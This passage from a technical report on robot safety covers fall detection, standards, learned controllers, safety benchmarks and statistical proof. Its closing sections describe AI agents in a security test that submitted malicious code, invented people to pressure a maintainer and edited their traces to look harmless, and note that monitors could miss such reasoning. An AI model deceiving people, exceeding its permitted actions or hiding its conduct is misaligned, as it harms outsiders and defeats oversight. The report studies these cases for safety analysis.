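In five new runs of the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states but only 70.0% of the safe ones. If 350 of 1,000 states were unsafe, the network would miss about 21 of them and raise a false alarm in 195 of the 650 safe states. If every alarm stopped the robot, it would get little work done. The team could make the network more cautious, but in simulation, when it recognised 99.4% of unsafe states, it recognised only 62% of safe ones.

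In most of the unsafe cases, the robot's legs were still and its upper body hit something as it moved into the stopping posture, so the percentages are weaker evidence about falls than they appear. The risk was highest when the robot was picking up or placing the object, and low during steady walking. A stop that held the arms in place might work better during pickup and placement. Sun and colleagues suggest using the monitor's findings to improve the stopping controller.

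The monitor also became less reliable when the team increased the simulated floor friction, recognising 74.7% of unsafe states instead of 88.8%. A foot that would normally slip slightly gripped the floor instead, and the robot tripped over the edge of the foot. Laying rubber matting in a factory could therefore make the monitor less reliable.

Sun and colleagues argue that a detection rate above 99% satisfies SIL 2, a grade roughly equivalent to PL d. This is unconvincing because they reached that rate only in simulation, and because safety functions that are needed often are graded by their rate of dangerous failures per hour, not by the share of states they recognise. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, are more cautious. They say it can reduce the risk but gives a probability instead of a guarantee that an assessor could certify.

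### Lighter bodies, wheels, fall zones and fences

A lighter robot does less damage when it falls. Halving the weight halves the energy, although a robot of the same height would still hit the floor at about the same speed. But a lighter robot can also lift less, and customers seem to want more lifting capacity. Digit 5, for example, can carry about 23 kilograms, up from 16 for the previous model, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

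A robot can also soften its fall. According to New Equipment Digest's *Digit*, the robot can use its arms to slow its descent. This helps only if the arms still have power, and an arm that shoots out could hit someone nearby.

Replacing the legs with a wide, wheeled base eliminates most of the problem, and design changes like this come first in machine safety's order of preference. Claims Journal also describes legged humanoids as a bigger safety risk near people than comparable robots with wheels. However, wheels cannot climb stairs or step over obstacles. An integrator would need a good reason to choose legs for the palletising cell, which stands on the flat floor of a packing hall.

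Where a task needs legs, the integrator can keep people out of the area a falling robot could reach. For a robot of Digit's size, allowing for its arms and load, this might be a circle with a radius of 2.5 metres, or about 20 square metres. The circle moves with the robot, so sensors have to monitor it, and the robot has to slow down or stop in narrow aisles.

A fence strong enough to hold a falling robot protects people whatever the robot's software does, but it takes up floor space. An Agility executive told Claims Journal that nobody could put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needed its own 10-by-20 walled cell. Assuming he meant feet, the cells would cover about 2,800 square metres. Fences also rule out tasks that the robot would share with people, which are a main reason for buying a humanoid.

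### Falls and near misses

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a safeguard that created a hazard. The company connected an early Digit robot to an external safety controller, but the robot would fall if it lost communication with the controller. The company then put a safety controller on the robot itself and added a category 1 stop.

Rodney Brooks, a founder of iRobot, has kept about three metres away from walking robots since a close encounter with a falling Digit robot, according to a summary of Ars Technica's *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots*. Falls can also damage the robot dangerously. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a robot in China that ran into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks.

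Such cases show how humanoids can fail but not how often. Videos of robots kicking or stumbling spread widely online, usually without enough detail to establish the cause. The American accident counts end in 2022 or earlier, before companies began using humanoids in significant numbers.

Operating experience is still too short to show that these robots' stops meet PL d. Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots have run for more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Even if their stops had never failed dangerously in that time, the record would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 46 times the highest rate allowed for PL d. Demonstrating PL d in this way would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure.

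### The standard in preparation

No existing international safety standard properly covers these machines. The British standards body, BSI, explains in its notice of a proposed new standard, *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing robots and that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around. ISO 13482 covers service robots but not industrial workplaces.

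ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It applies to industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". By ISO's definition, these robots need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They include four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. The standard excludes robots in homes and other non-industrial places, and robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. The first part covers the robot, and a second part will cover its integration into a workplace, the same division as in ISO 10218.

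In mid-2026 the text was a committee draft, still open to comments from experts on the responsible ISO committee. A wider round of comments and voting has to follow. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier involved in the work, says development began in July 2025 and should take three years, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. European standards bodies began adopting the text in January 2026, and ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists the project under the EU's Machinery Regulation. If the Commission adds the finished standard to its official list, makers who follow it will gain the presumption of conformity.

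China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that they recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. At that speed, the robot in the earlier example would still need an extra step to stop. Most of the other requirements the newspaper mentions concern performance, such as how reliably a robot grasps objects. Mandatory standards on mechanical and electrical safety are at a much earlier stage. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) reports that the industry ministry invited comments on the plans from 3 to 9 December 2026.

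Such standards do not exist yet, and factories have mostly kept humanoids behind barriers. Agility Robotics says it did this with every robot it deployed before Digit 5, because the robots' onboard safety controller and controlled stop were not enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby. An integrator can design a fenced cell under existing standards, but has to assume the robot will fall. The fence must be strong enough to stop the robot, and workers need a way to make a fallen robot safe before they go in to lift it, since its motors may still have power and its software may try to make it stand up.

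## Robots driven by learned models

An engineer can work out every movement the palletising arm can make by reading its program, but nobody can do this with a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules. The most versatile kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which converts camera images and spoken or written requests into motor commands. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a VLA from Google DeepMind that controls an entire humanoid. Asked to put a watering can in a certain bin, the robot walks to a table, picks up the can and carries it to the shelf.

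### Why a passed test proves less

Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5, a well-known VLA, completed 96.6% of them. A harder version of LIBERO changes the goal of each task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of robots run by AI agents, reports that π0.5 and two other models at first completed at most 1% of the changed tasks. The scores were this low partly because the test software gave the models the old instruction but scored them on the new goal. With the right instruction, a version of π0.5 completed between 11% and 61%, depending on the set of tasks, which is still far below the score on the original LIBERO.

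Combining skills causes similar trouble. In another study the survey covers, one picking skill worked 96.5% of the time by itself, but robots that chained several skills got only about a fifth of the way through their tasks on average. A major reason was that each skill left things slightly out of place, so the next skill started from a situation unlike those in its training.

A robot can complete a task and still move dangerously. Fan and colleagues checked recorded movements against limits such as 200 newtons of contact force, 15 degrees of tilt for a carried object and 5 millimetres of movement for any object the robot should have left alone. Fifteen models completed more than 90% of the LIBERO tasks, yet each broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of its attempts. In a simulated kitchen, 38% to 56% of the successful attempts broke at least one. The simulations contained no people, and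 some violations, such as moving a salt shaker six millimetres, would injure nobody, so these figures are not injury rates. But they show that an integrator cannot use a high success rate as evidence of safety.

### A safety controller around the learned one

Engineers usually separate motion control from safety. The learned controller generates motion commands, and a much simpler safety controller limits the robot's speed, workspace and force, or stops it. The safety controller compares a few measured numbers with fixed limits, so engineers can test each limit and calculate a performance level for the circuit.

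The integrator can then assume that the arm may go anywhere inside its limits at the highest permitted speed, without having to predict what the learned controller will do. Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, argues that existing standards are inadequate for AI-driven robots because many safety practices assume predictable, pre-programmed paths. He is right that fixed fences are a poor fit for robots that move around and change tasks, but a fence outside the arm's restricted space works for any path, learned or programmed. Sharif, whose company sells robot safety software, also wants a predictable "safety kernel" underneath the AI, which is much the same separation.

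Suppose the company replaces the palletising program with a VLA so that workers can ask the robot to put torn sacks aside. A torn sack has slid towards the loading opening, 40 centimetres beyond the boundary of the restricted space. The VLA proposes to fetch it:

1. The VLA sends a series of joint positions that would take the gripper to the sack at 2.4 metres per second.
2. Ordinary software, similar to the motion filters used for separation monitoring, slows the movement to 2.0 metres per second. It has no performance level, so the safety calculation gives it no credit.
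3. The safety controller reads the arm's actual position and speed from its own monitored sensors. It does not use the VLA's proposal at all.
4. At this speed the arm would travel 6 centimetres in the 0.03 seconds the safety controller needs to react, and another 30 while braking. The safety controller therefore triggers a protective stop 36 centimetres before the boundary.
5. The arm stops at the boundary, and the restart interlock keeps it there until someone resets it.

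The robot would stop in the same way if the VLA had misinterpreted the spoken request or misclassified a worker's jacket as a sack. This protection depends on keeping the two controllers separate. The VLA must not be able to change the safety settings, and the safety controller must not rely on the VLA's estimates, such as the weight of the load. The safety limits can also become inadequate when a robot picks up whatever it finds. A contact force that is acceptable for a padded gripper is no longer acceptable if the gripper is holding a knife that someone left on a pallet.

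After the reset, the VLA may well propose the same movement again. To avoid nuisance stops, the ordinary software should reject targets beyond the boundary before the arm moves, and call a person after repeated failures.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping a robot partway through an action can also create risks, as when an arm halts while tipping a container of hot liquid. He recommends withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random points and checking whether it ends up in an approved state. This test suits learned controllers because nobody can list all the moments at which a stop might come.

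### Hazards that no speed or force limit catches

A kitchen robot could burn a four-year-old by offering the child a pan straight off the stove, even while obeying all its limits on speed, position and force. The arm could move at 0.2 metres per second, stay inside its permitted space and touch the child with less than five newtons. Keeping the robot a metre away from children would prevent the burn, but it would also stop the robot handing them a cup of water.

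Mixing two cleaning products is even harder to detect. If the robot slowly pours an acidic cleaner into a bucket that contains bleach, the mixture gives off toxic chlorine gas, which can harm people the robot has not touched or come near.

Engineers can add a conventional safeguard for each such hazard they anticipate. A temperature sensor could keep the gripper closed around hot objects when a person is close, and a barcode reader could block the pouring of listed chemicals. But a hot pan may have a cool handle, and a bottle may have been refilled with something that doesn't match its barcode. *When the World Is the Test Suite* likewise observes that speed limits and workspace boundaries are easier to specify and enforce than the intent behind a new instruction. No list of special rules would be complete for a robot that accepts any request.

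### Teaching the model to judge danger

The next step is to train the model to recognise such situations. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV series of tests measures this ability. In the first version, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), two models already agreed with human judgements on about 90% of questions based on hospital injury records.

The second version is harder and adds images and video. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* They used an AI model to turn reports from American emergency departments into short scenarios. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The tested model must name the likely injury and its severity, then judge whether a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother, would reduce the risk. Human raters supplied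 the correct answers, and the team removed scenarios on which the raters disagreed too much.

| Material | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 319 written scenarios | Name the likely injury | 92.3% correct on average for three leading models |
| The same scenarios | Judge the effect of a proposed action | 74% correct for the best models |
| 287 generated videos | Find the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury | Gemini 2.5 Pro within half a second in 56% of videos |
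| 164 images, each with a rule such as a weight limit | Point only to objects the robot may handle | Rule broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models were better at describing danger than at deciding how to respond. The video result is also less reassuring than it looks, because an answer that comes half a second after the last chance to act is too late.

These scores are from September 2025, and newer models do better. Jindal and colleagues reduced one model's rule-breaking below that of every other model they tested by training it on only 200 further examples. In April 2026, Graesser and Xu (2026) reported in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that the model was better than a general-purpose Gemini model at perceiving injury risks, by 6% in text and 10% in video. The next model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans a robot's tasks and passes the movements to a VLA. According to *Introducing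 Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), the model halted a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. Google DeepMind introduced a third test with this model, ASIMOV-Agentic, which covers decisions during a task, for example whether the planning model blocks unsafe actions and calls for human help when it is uncertain.

Jindal and colleagues hope that closing the remaining gaps will let AI systems meet standards such as ISO 13849-1. Higher scores alone would not be enough. A model that judges 99% of dangerous situations correctly and faces one an hour would fail about once in 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the highest rate allowed for PL d. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, also notes that ASIMOV-Agentic tests the model's behaviour and does not certify a complete robot at a particular site.

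Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbids users to rely on the model for safety-critical work. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes an earlier model, explains that stopping for people is a research feature and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company treats the model's judgement as one layer of safety alongside physical and operational safeguards.

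### From judging to acting

A model that recognises a danger in a written question may still cause it when controlling a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) gave seven leading models the same harmful requests in different forms. The models refused 73% of the requests as text but only 18% to 25% when controlling a simulated two-armed robot. On the real robot, six models that directed the position of its grippers refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot.

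These failures matter even when nobody intends misuse. In some cases the models did not identify the hazard. In others they identified it but did not work out the consequences, or acted anyway. *SayDo* (2026) also found that text tests did not reliably predict how some models behaved when they controlled a robot. Anyone assessing a robot therefore needs to test the model while it controls the machine, through the same software that will connect them in use.

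Refusal training on robot tasks can make a model much less likely to carry out dangerous requests. *HazardArena* (2026) taught a VLA called π0 to do harmless tasks with a real arm, then gave it dangerous requests that needed similar movements, such as handing something to a baby or mixing cleaning products. The arm completed 39.6% of the dangerous requests. After training that included refusals, it completed 0.4%, or two in 500 trials, and did the harmless tasks about as well as before.

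This is the best evidence that a robot can learn to refuse, but it covers only five kinds of danger, all of which appeared in the training. The arm also completed fewer than half of the harmless tasks, so it may have failed some of the dangerous ones through clumsiness rather than refusal. *HazardArena* warns against treating a low completion rate as proof of refusal.

A robot can be too cautious. A kitchen robot that refused to carry any knife would be of little use. *SayDo* suggests a separate monitor that checks each pouring or placing command against written records. For cleaning products, the records could list dangerous combinations. The monitor would work even when the model recognised the hazard but carried on. However, it would catch only listed combinations, and only if the robot had identified the bottle correctly.

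### Learned detectors inside safety functions

Engineers could also use a learned model within the safety function itself. A camera with a trained neural network might distinguish a person from a pallet at the loading opening, which a light curtain cannot do. There would then be no need to mute the curtain while a pallet passes, so nobody could slip in beside the pallet while the curtain was off.

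The difficulty is showing that the detector is reliable enough. The driver in the palletising cell passes through the opening about three times an hour. If the detector missed one entry in 10,000, which would be excellent for most uses of image recognition, it would fail 3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. That is 300 times the maximum rate for PL d, which would allow at most one miss in about three million entries.

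A person-detection network's misses would be systematic. A network trained without images of people in reflective suits may miss a person wearing one every time, whereas a contact is equally likely to weld on any day. Adding a second network helps little if both were trained on the same images.

Changing the controller can also expose gaps in a learned checker. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a simulated arm that sometimes left an object hovering over a tray instead of setting it down. The checker was an AI model that judged the results from images. After engineers tuned the arm's controller, the arm failed less often, so far fewer of these failures got past the checker. But the checker now accepted 50% of the remaining failures, up from 31%, because more of them were of a kind it could not recognise. An integrator who updates a learned controller should therefore retest the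 learned checker, even if the checker itself has not changed.

Such a detector is safer if it can add stops but never prevent them. A camera could slow the palletising arm when it detects someone kneeling behind a stack of sacks, while the light curtain can still stop the arm whatever the camera detects. If the network misses the person, the cell is no less safe than it was without the camera. This arrangement causes more nuisance stops, and the curtain still cannot distinguish a pallet from a person.

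### What the standards and EU law require

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, discusses AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. As the certification company Nemko explains, a technical report gives information and advice but no binding requirements. Manufacturers therefore cannot claim to comply with TR 5469 the way they can with ISO 13849-1.

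A follow-on series, TS 22440, is meant to go further, with one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part lists the same three uses of AI. The committee registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024, and the comment period on a draft of the examples part closed on 11 April 2026. Until the series is finished, a maker who wants to use a neural network as a safety device has to build most of the safety argument from scratch.

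The EU's Machinery Regulation is stricter and will apply sooner, from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January in the text first published in 2023). The makers of most machines may assess conformity themselves, but an independent body must assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, even if the maker has followed a harmonised standard. When a maker builds a learned safety system of this kind into a machine, only that system needs the independent assessment.

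The Regulation also sets requirements for control systems with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy. These systems must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must make it possible to correct the machine at all times. Safety software must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

The wording clearly covers software that keeps learning after sale. It is less clear whether it also covers a network that the maker trains once and then freezes, because the Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A cautious maker would plan for the independent assessment in both cases. The rule also gives makers a reason to choose the separated architecture, since a VLA that plays no part in a safety function does not trigger the assessment, while a learned person detector that stops the robot may.

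### Proof by design and proof by mileage

If nobody can analyse a learned system, its maker could instead run it for a long time and count the failures. For a constant failure rate λ, the probability of seeing no failure in T hours is e<sup>−λT</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the limit for PL d, this probability must be no more than 5% when λ is exactly 10⁻⁶:

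T = ln(20) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3.0 million hours

A single robot would have to run continuously for about 342 years to accumulate the required 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, while 500 robots working 6,000 hours a year would take one year. One dangerous failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. PL e would require 30 million hours without a failure. The hours count only for the software that ran and the conditions it met, so a maker that retrains its model every month would never accumulate enough.

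Proof by design needs much less testing because engineers can test the parts separately and quickly. A contactor that switches once a second completes 1.3 million operations in 15 days. Engineers then calculate from the circuit's known structure what happens when one contactor fails. A neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates.

Self-driving cars provide the largest record of safety evidence from miles driven. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo has an interest in the result, which also depends heavily on which drivers count as comparable. But even if Waymo had overstated the human crash rate by 50%, its cars would still have had 73% fewer injury crashes.

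The figure is an average over the roads the cars drove on, so it can hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. On 11 November 2026, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and one had tried to pass a police traffic break. The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says nobody was hurt and its cars hit nothing, so the incidents would not have changed the injury statistics. The company then stopped freeway rides in all five American areas where it offered them, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

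A car can be much safer than a human driver on most roads and still handle closed lanes badly, so the department and the statistics do not contradict each other. If a regulator had waited for the problem to appear in the injury figures, people would already have been hurt, perhaps road workers.

Factory robots have no comparable baseline because their accident records don't include hours of exposure. To create one, makers would have to record hours, stops and near misses from the first installation.

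KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the restriction on Waymo lasts until the company corrects the problems. Demonstrating the correction through ordinary driving would be slow. Suppose the target is for cars to wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, and a car meets a closure every 5,000 freeway miles. Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without an error, or 15 million miles. It could stage that many on a test track far sooner, but they would include only the layouts of cones, signs and police cars that its engineers had thought of.

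## Harm by malfunction and harm by intent

The calculations behind interlocks and light curtains assume that nobody is trying to hurt anyone. A worker is inside the palletising robot's cell clearing jams about 3% of the time, and a random fault that starts the robot is no more likely then than at any other time. Someone who wanted to injure the worker would start the robot while the worker was inside.

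### Three causes of the same blow

Suppose the palletising arm hits the driver who is fetching a full pallet. The injury would be the same in each of these cases, but the cause would not:

- The brakes have worn, so the arm stops too late. Nobody intended any harm.
- A colleague with a grudge watches the driver go in and then starts the robot. A person intended the harm and used the robot to cause it.
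- A learned controller, trained to stack as many sacks per hour as possible, has come to swing the arm close to people because they then stay away and the line stops less often. One swing connects. The machine selected a harmful act as a means to its aim.

The last case is easy to confuse with a controller that takes the shortest path and hits a driver who happens to be on it. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the plan would have worked as well with nobody there. The shortest path would still have worked, but a swing meant to keep people away achieves nothing in an empty cell.

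Injuries that result when workers bypass an interlock count as harm by malfunction, as do injuries caused by worn brakes. The workers bypass the interlock deliberately, but they do it to finish a job and do not want anyone to be injured.

### Whose accident?

Calling something an accident means that somebody did not intend it, but doesn't specify who. The blow was an accident from the point of view of the company that trained the controller, because the company never wanted the arm to threaten people. However, training had favoured that movement in the controller because of its effect on people.

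AI researchers have long used the word in the first sense. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Misalignment is an accident by this definition, however persistently the system pursues its aim.

The definition is reasonable, but it can mislead an investigator. An employer that treats the blow as an ordinary accident may measure the stopping time, fit new brakes and move the light curtain back. A controller trained to keep people away could then do so in another way, such as pushing a pallet into the opening.

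### Two ways of sorting AI risks

Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of highly capable AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), sorts risks into four areas by who, if anyone, has bad intent. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match skilled people at a wide range of tasks. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, sorts risks into three groups.

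| What happens | Google DeepMind | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| A user makes the AI cause harm | Misuse | Malicious use |
| The AI knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend | Misalignment | Malfunction |
| The AI causes harm without knowing it | Mistake | Malfunction |
| Many parties interact and no single one is at fault | Structural risk | Systemic risk |

The main difference is in the middle rows. The International AI Safety Report places unreliable systems and loss of control under the same heading because no person wants the harm in either case. Shah and colleagues separate them because they call for different defences. They argue that testing and other standard safety engineering work well against mistakes, while a misaligned system has to be treated as an adversary. Their division is more useful for choosing safeguards. An inspector who has just arrived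 at an accident may prefer the broader heading, because it does not require a judgement about what the system knew.

It is difficult to judge whether an AI knows that its output is harmful. Shah and colleagues say it "knows" if the reason for the harmful output lies in the system or its training, even if the system could not put that reason into words. They call this an intrinsic reason, as opposed to an extrinsic one, which lies in the surroundings. In their example of an extrinsic reason, an AI tells a joke about death that would normally be funny, but nobody has told it that the user is at a funeral.

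A kitchen robot might hand a child a hot pan because its training rewarded fast delivery and ignored burns. That reason is intrinsic to the robot, so the case counts as misalignment. Handing over the pan counts as a mistake if somebody had just taken it out of an oven in another room and the robot had no means of detecting the heat.

This makes misalignment a very broad category. Shah and colleagues include software that rejects loan applications from minority groups because of a statistical bias, although nobody would say the software chose harm as a means to an end. A robot can therefore be misaligned in their sense without intending, in the ordinary sense, to injure anyone.

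They also acknowledge that the areas overlap, and defences in one can weaken another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current methods of aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think other methods could avoid this. For example, a robot that carries out its user's wishes more faithfully is also more useful to a user who wants to hurt someone.

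### What Dennett required for blame

In his 1997 essay "When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?", the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked what it would take to hold a machine responsible for a death. The essay begins with a 1981 accident in Japan in which a robot arm crushed a repairman against another machine. Dennett thought an American newspaper carried the story because people imagine that a robot might have a mind, and so might be capable of murder.

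Murder requires a guilty mind as well as a death. Dennett starts his account of a guilty mind with the intentional system, which is anything whose behaviour we can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The chess computer Deep Blue is an intentional system because the best way to predict its next move is to assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are.

But Deep Blue cannot be blamed for anything. Dennett thought that moral responsibility also requires higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs and desires about one's own beliefs and desires. An agent with this ability can notice that it wants something, ask whether it should, and decide against it. HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, appears to have this ability, so Dennett asked whether it had an excuse, as a court would with a human defendant. Its makers had given it conflicting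 instructions, and the crew were planning to disconnect it.

Language models complicate this test because they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing about motives and regrets. A model can write fluently about its own aims whether or not anything inside it corresponds to the words. Dennett could answer that we should look at conduct over time instead of what the model says. Courts often infer intent this way, for example when a defendant prepared an attack and hid the evidence.

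This answer is more useful for engineering than for assigning blame. A safeguard designer needs to know only whether the machine will look for another route when something blocks the first one, and its behavior can show that. Blame also raises the question of whether the machine could have examined its aim and rejected it, which behavior alone may never settle.

### Attacks on safety controllers

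The best-known attack on industrial safety equipment took place at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. Intruders installed malicious software, later named TRITON, on the controllers meant to shut the plant down if a process became dangerous. These controllers did the same kind of job as the safety controller in the palletising cell.

Nobody was hurt. Some of the controllers detected an inconsistency during their internal checks and shut the process down, and investigators then found the software. The security company FireEye judged that the intruders had probably been developing a way to cause physical damage and had triggered the shutdown by mistake. The US Justice Department later charged an employee of a Russian government research institute.

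Fail-safe design therefore helped against intruders its designers may never have considered. But it helped because the intruders made an error, which nobody could have predicted from a performance level.

A much simpler change could make the palletising cell dangerous. Suppose someone without authority doubles the robot's speed limit, and the stopping time rises from 0.30 to 0.60 seconds. With the response time and tolerance unchanged, the light curtain would need to be 1,600 × 0.70 + 128 = 1,248 millimetres from the hazard, but it is still at 768. As with worn brakes, the morning rod test would not reveal the problem.

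Hartmann and colleagues count cybersecurity among the main reasons for the 2025 revision of ISO 10218. The new edition includes requirements for cybersecurity and for protecting networked robots against unauthorised access. It also now requires makers to give users information about cybersecurity and software management. In the palletising cell, this would mean controlling who can change the safety settings and keeping the safety controller off networks it does not need. The employer would also have to remove the access of people who leave, because the robot maker cannot do so.

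Learned controllers give attackers another way to cause harm. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *ANNIE* that someone who tampers with a learned robot's camera images can make it break limits based on ISO/TS 15066 in at least half of attempts.

### Has a robot chosen to injure someone?

None of the robot accidents that American, Japanese and Korean investigators and journalists have described in detail is a confirmed case of a robot harming someone intentionally. In those accidents the robot was following its program, or resumed it after a reset or a sensor signal. A written program of that kind has no goal, so it cannot choose a harmful act to achieve one.

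This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The American accident counts cover years when few robots had learned controllers. If a learned controller did drive people away by swinging the robot at them, the first injury would probably be recorded as a worker struck by a robot. To find out more, investigators would need the controller's data from before the blow. The EU's Machinery Regulation may not require that data to be recorded, because the controller that generates the movements may not count as safety software.

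### The closest evidence comes from software

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. The institute had been testing AI agents, models that work through long tasks by themselves, on a simulated computer network where each agent had to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

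Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, accounted for 17 of these actions. In the worst sequence, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people who pressed the project's maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly questioned the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

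Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. That rate is high, but it should not be applied to the model in ordinary use because the test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions also implied that the task had no permitted solution, although agents misbehaved in some runs without that error too.

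It is also unclear what the agent thought was real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent concluded that the website hosting the project was "genuinely real". But it treated the project's developers as part of the exercise. If it was simply wrong about them, the attack would look more like a mistake than a harm chosen as a means to an end.

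In October, AISI (2026) published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and a technical study that tested this explanation. In the study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the code and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tools and no internet, or asked it about the maintainer.

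After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every trial. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 trials.

A simple mistake cannot explain this, because correcting the mistake should have stopped the attacks. The results don't show a wish to hurt anyone either. In the original incident the attack served the assigned task, and Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was reasoning towards whatever conclusion allowed it to continue, which they call "motivated reasoning". For example, it argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, even though many real programmers use such files too. Mythos 5 and the other models that attacked often did so without considering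 harm to people at all.

The word "intent" fits well enough for an engineer to plan for an adversary, because the agent chose deception as a means and adapted it when it met resistance. Blame in Dennett's sense would also require that the agent had examined its aim and chosen to keep it. A system's answers about harm are poor evidence of this if it acts differently while working.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer, including two that never did. The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised far more often that they might be in a test, which may partly explain the improvement. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that the results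 it was receiving were fabricated.

At least one related case occurred outside a test. Anthropic (2026) describes how a volunteer for matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, rejected code proposed by an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. This harmed a person as a means to an end, although the harm was to his reputation. None of this evidence involves a robot, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence on how far their findings extend beyond cybersecurity tasks.

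### How the cases differ

Malfunctions and ordinary errors caused the deaths and injuries involving robots that investigators have documented, and no one has confirmed a case in which a machine chose to cause harm. An employer with a limited budget should therefore begin with gates, brakes and the procedure for clearing jams.

A single robot arm kills at most the few people near it, whatever the cause, so the worst possible outcome depends largely on how many robots can go wrong together. Suppose a company has 1,000 robots, each with a safety function that fails dangerously once in a million hours, and the failures are independent. If the robots run 6,000 hours a year, two of these functions would fail in the same hour about once in 330 years. Shared software makes it possible for all the robots to go wrong together. An intruder who controlled the company's software updates could disable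 all 1,000 safety functions in one night. Even without an intruder, if every robot used the same learned controller, any harmful behavior it picked up in training would be present in all of them.

Wear usually produces warning signs, such as a stopping time that increases from one inspection to the next, but an intruder has good reason to avoid leaving any. A learned system may also show no warning signs, even to someone who reads its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

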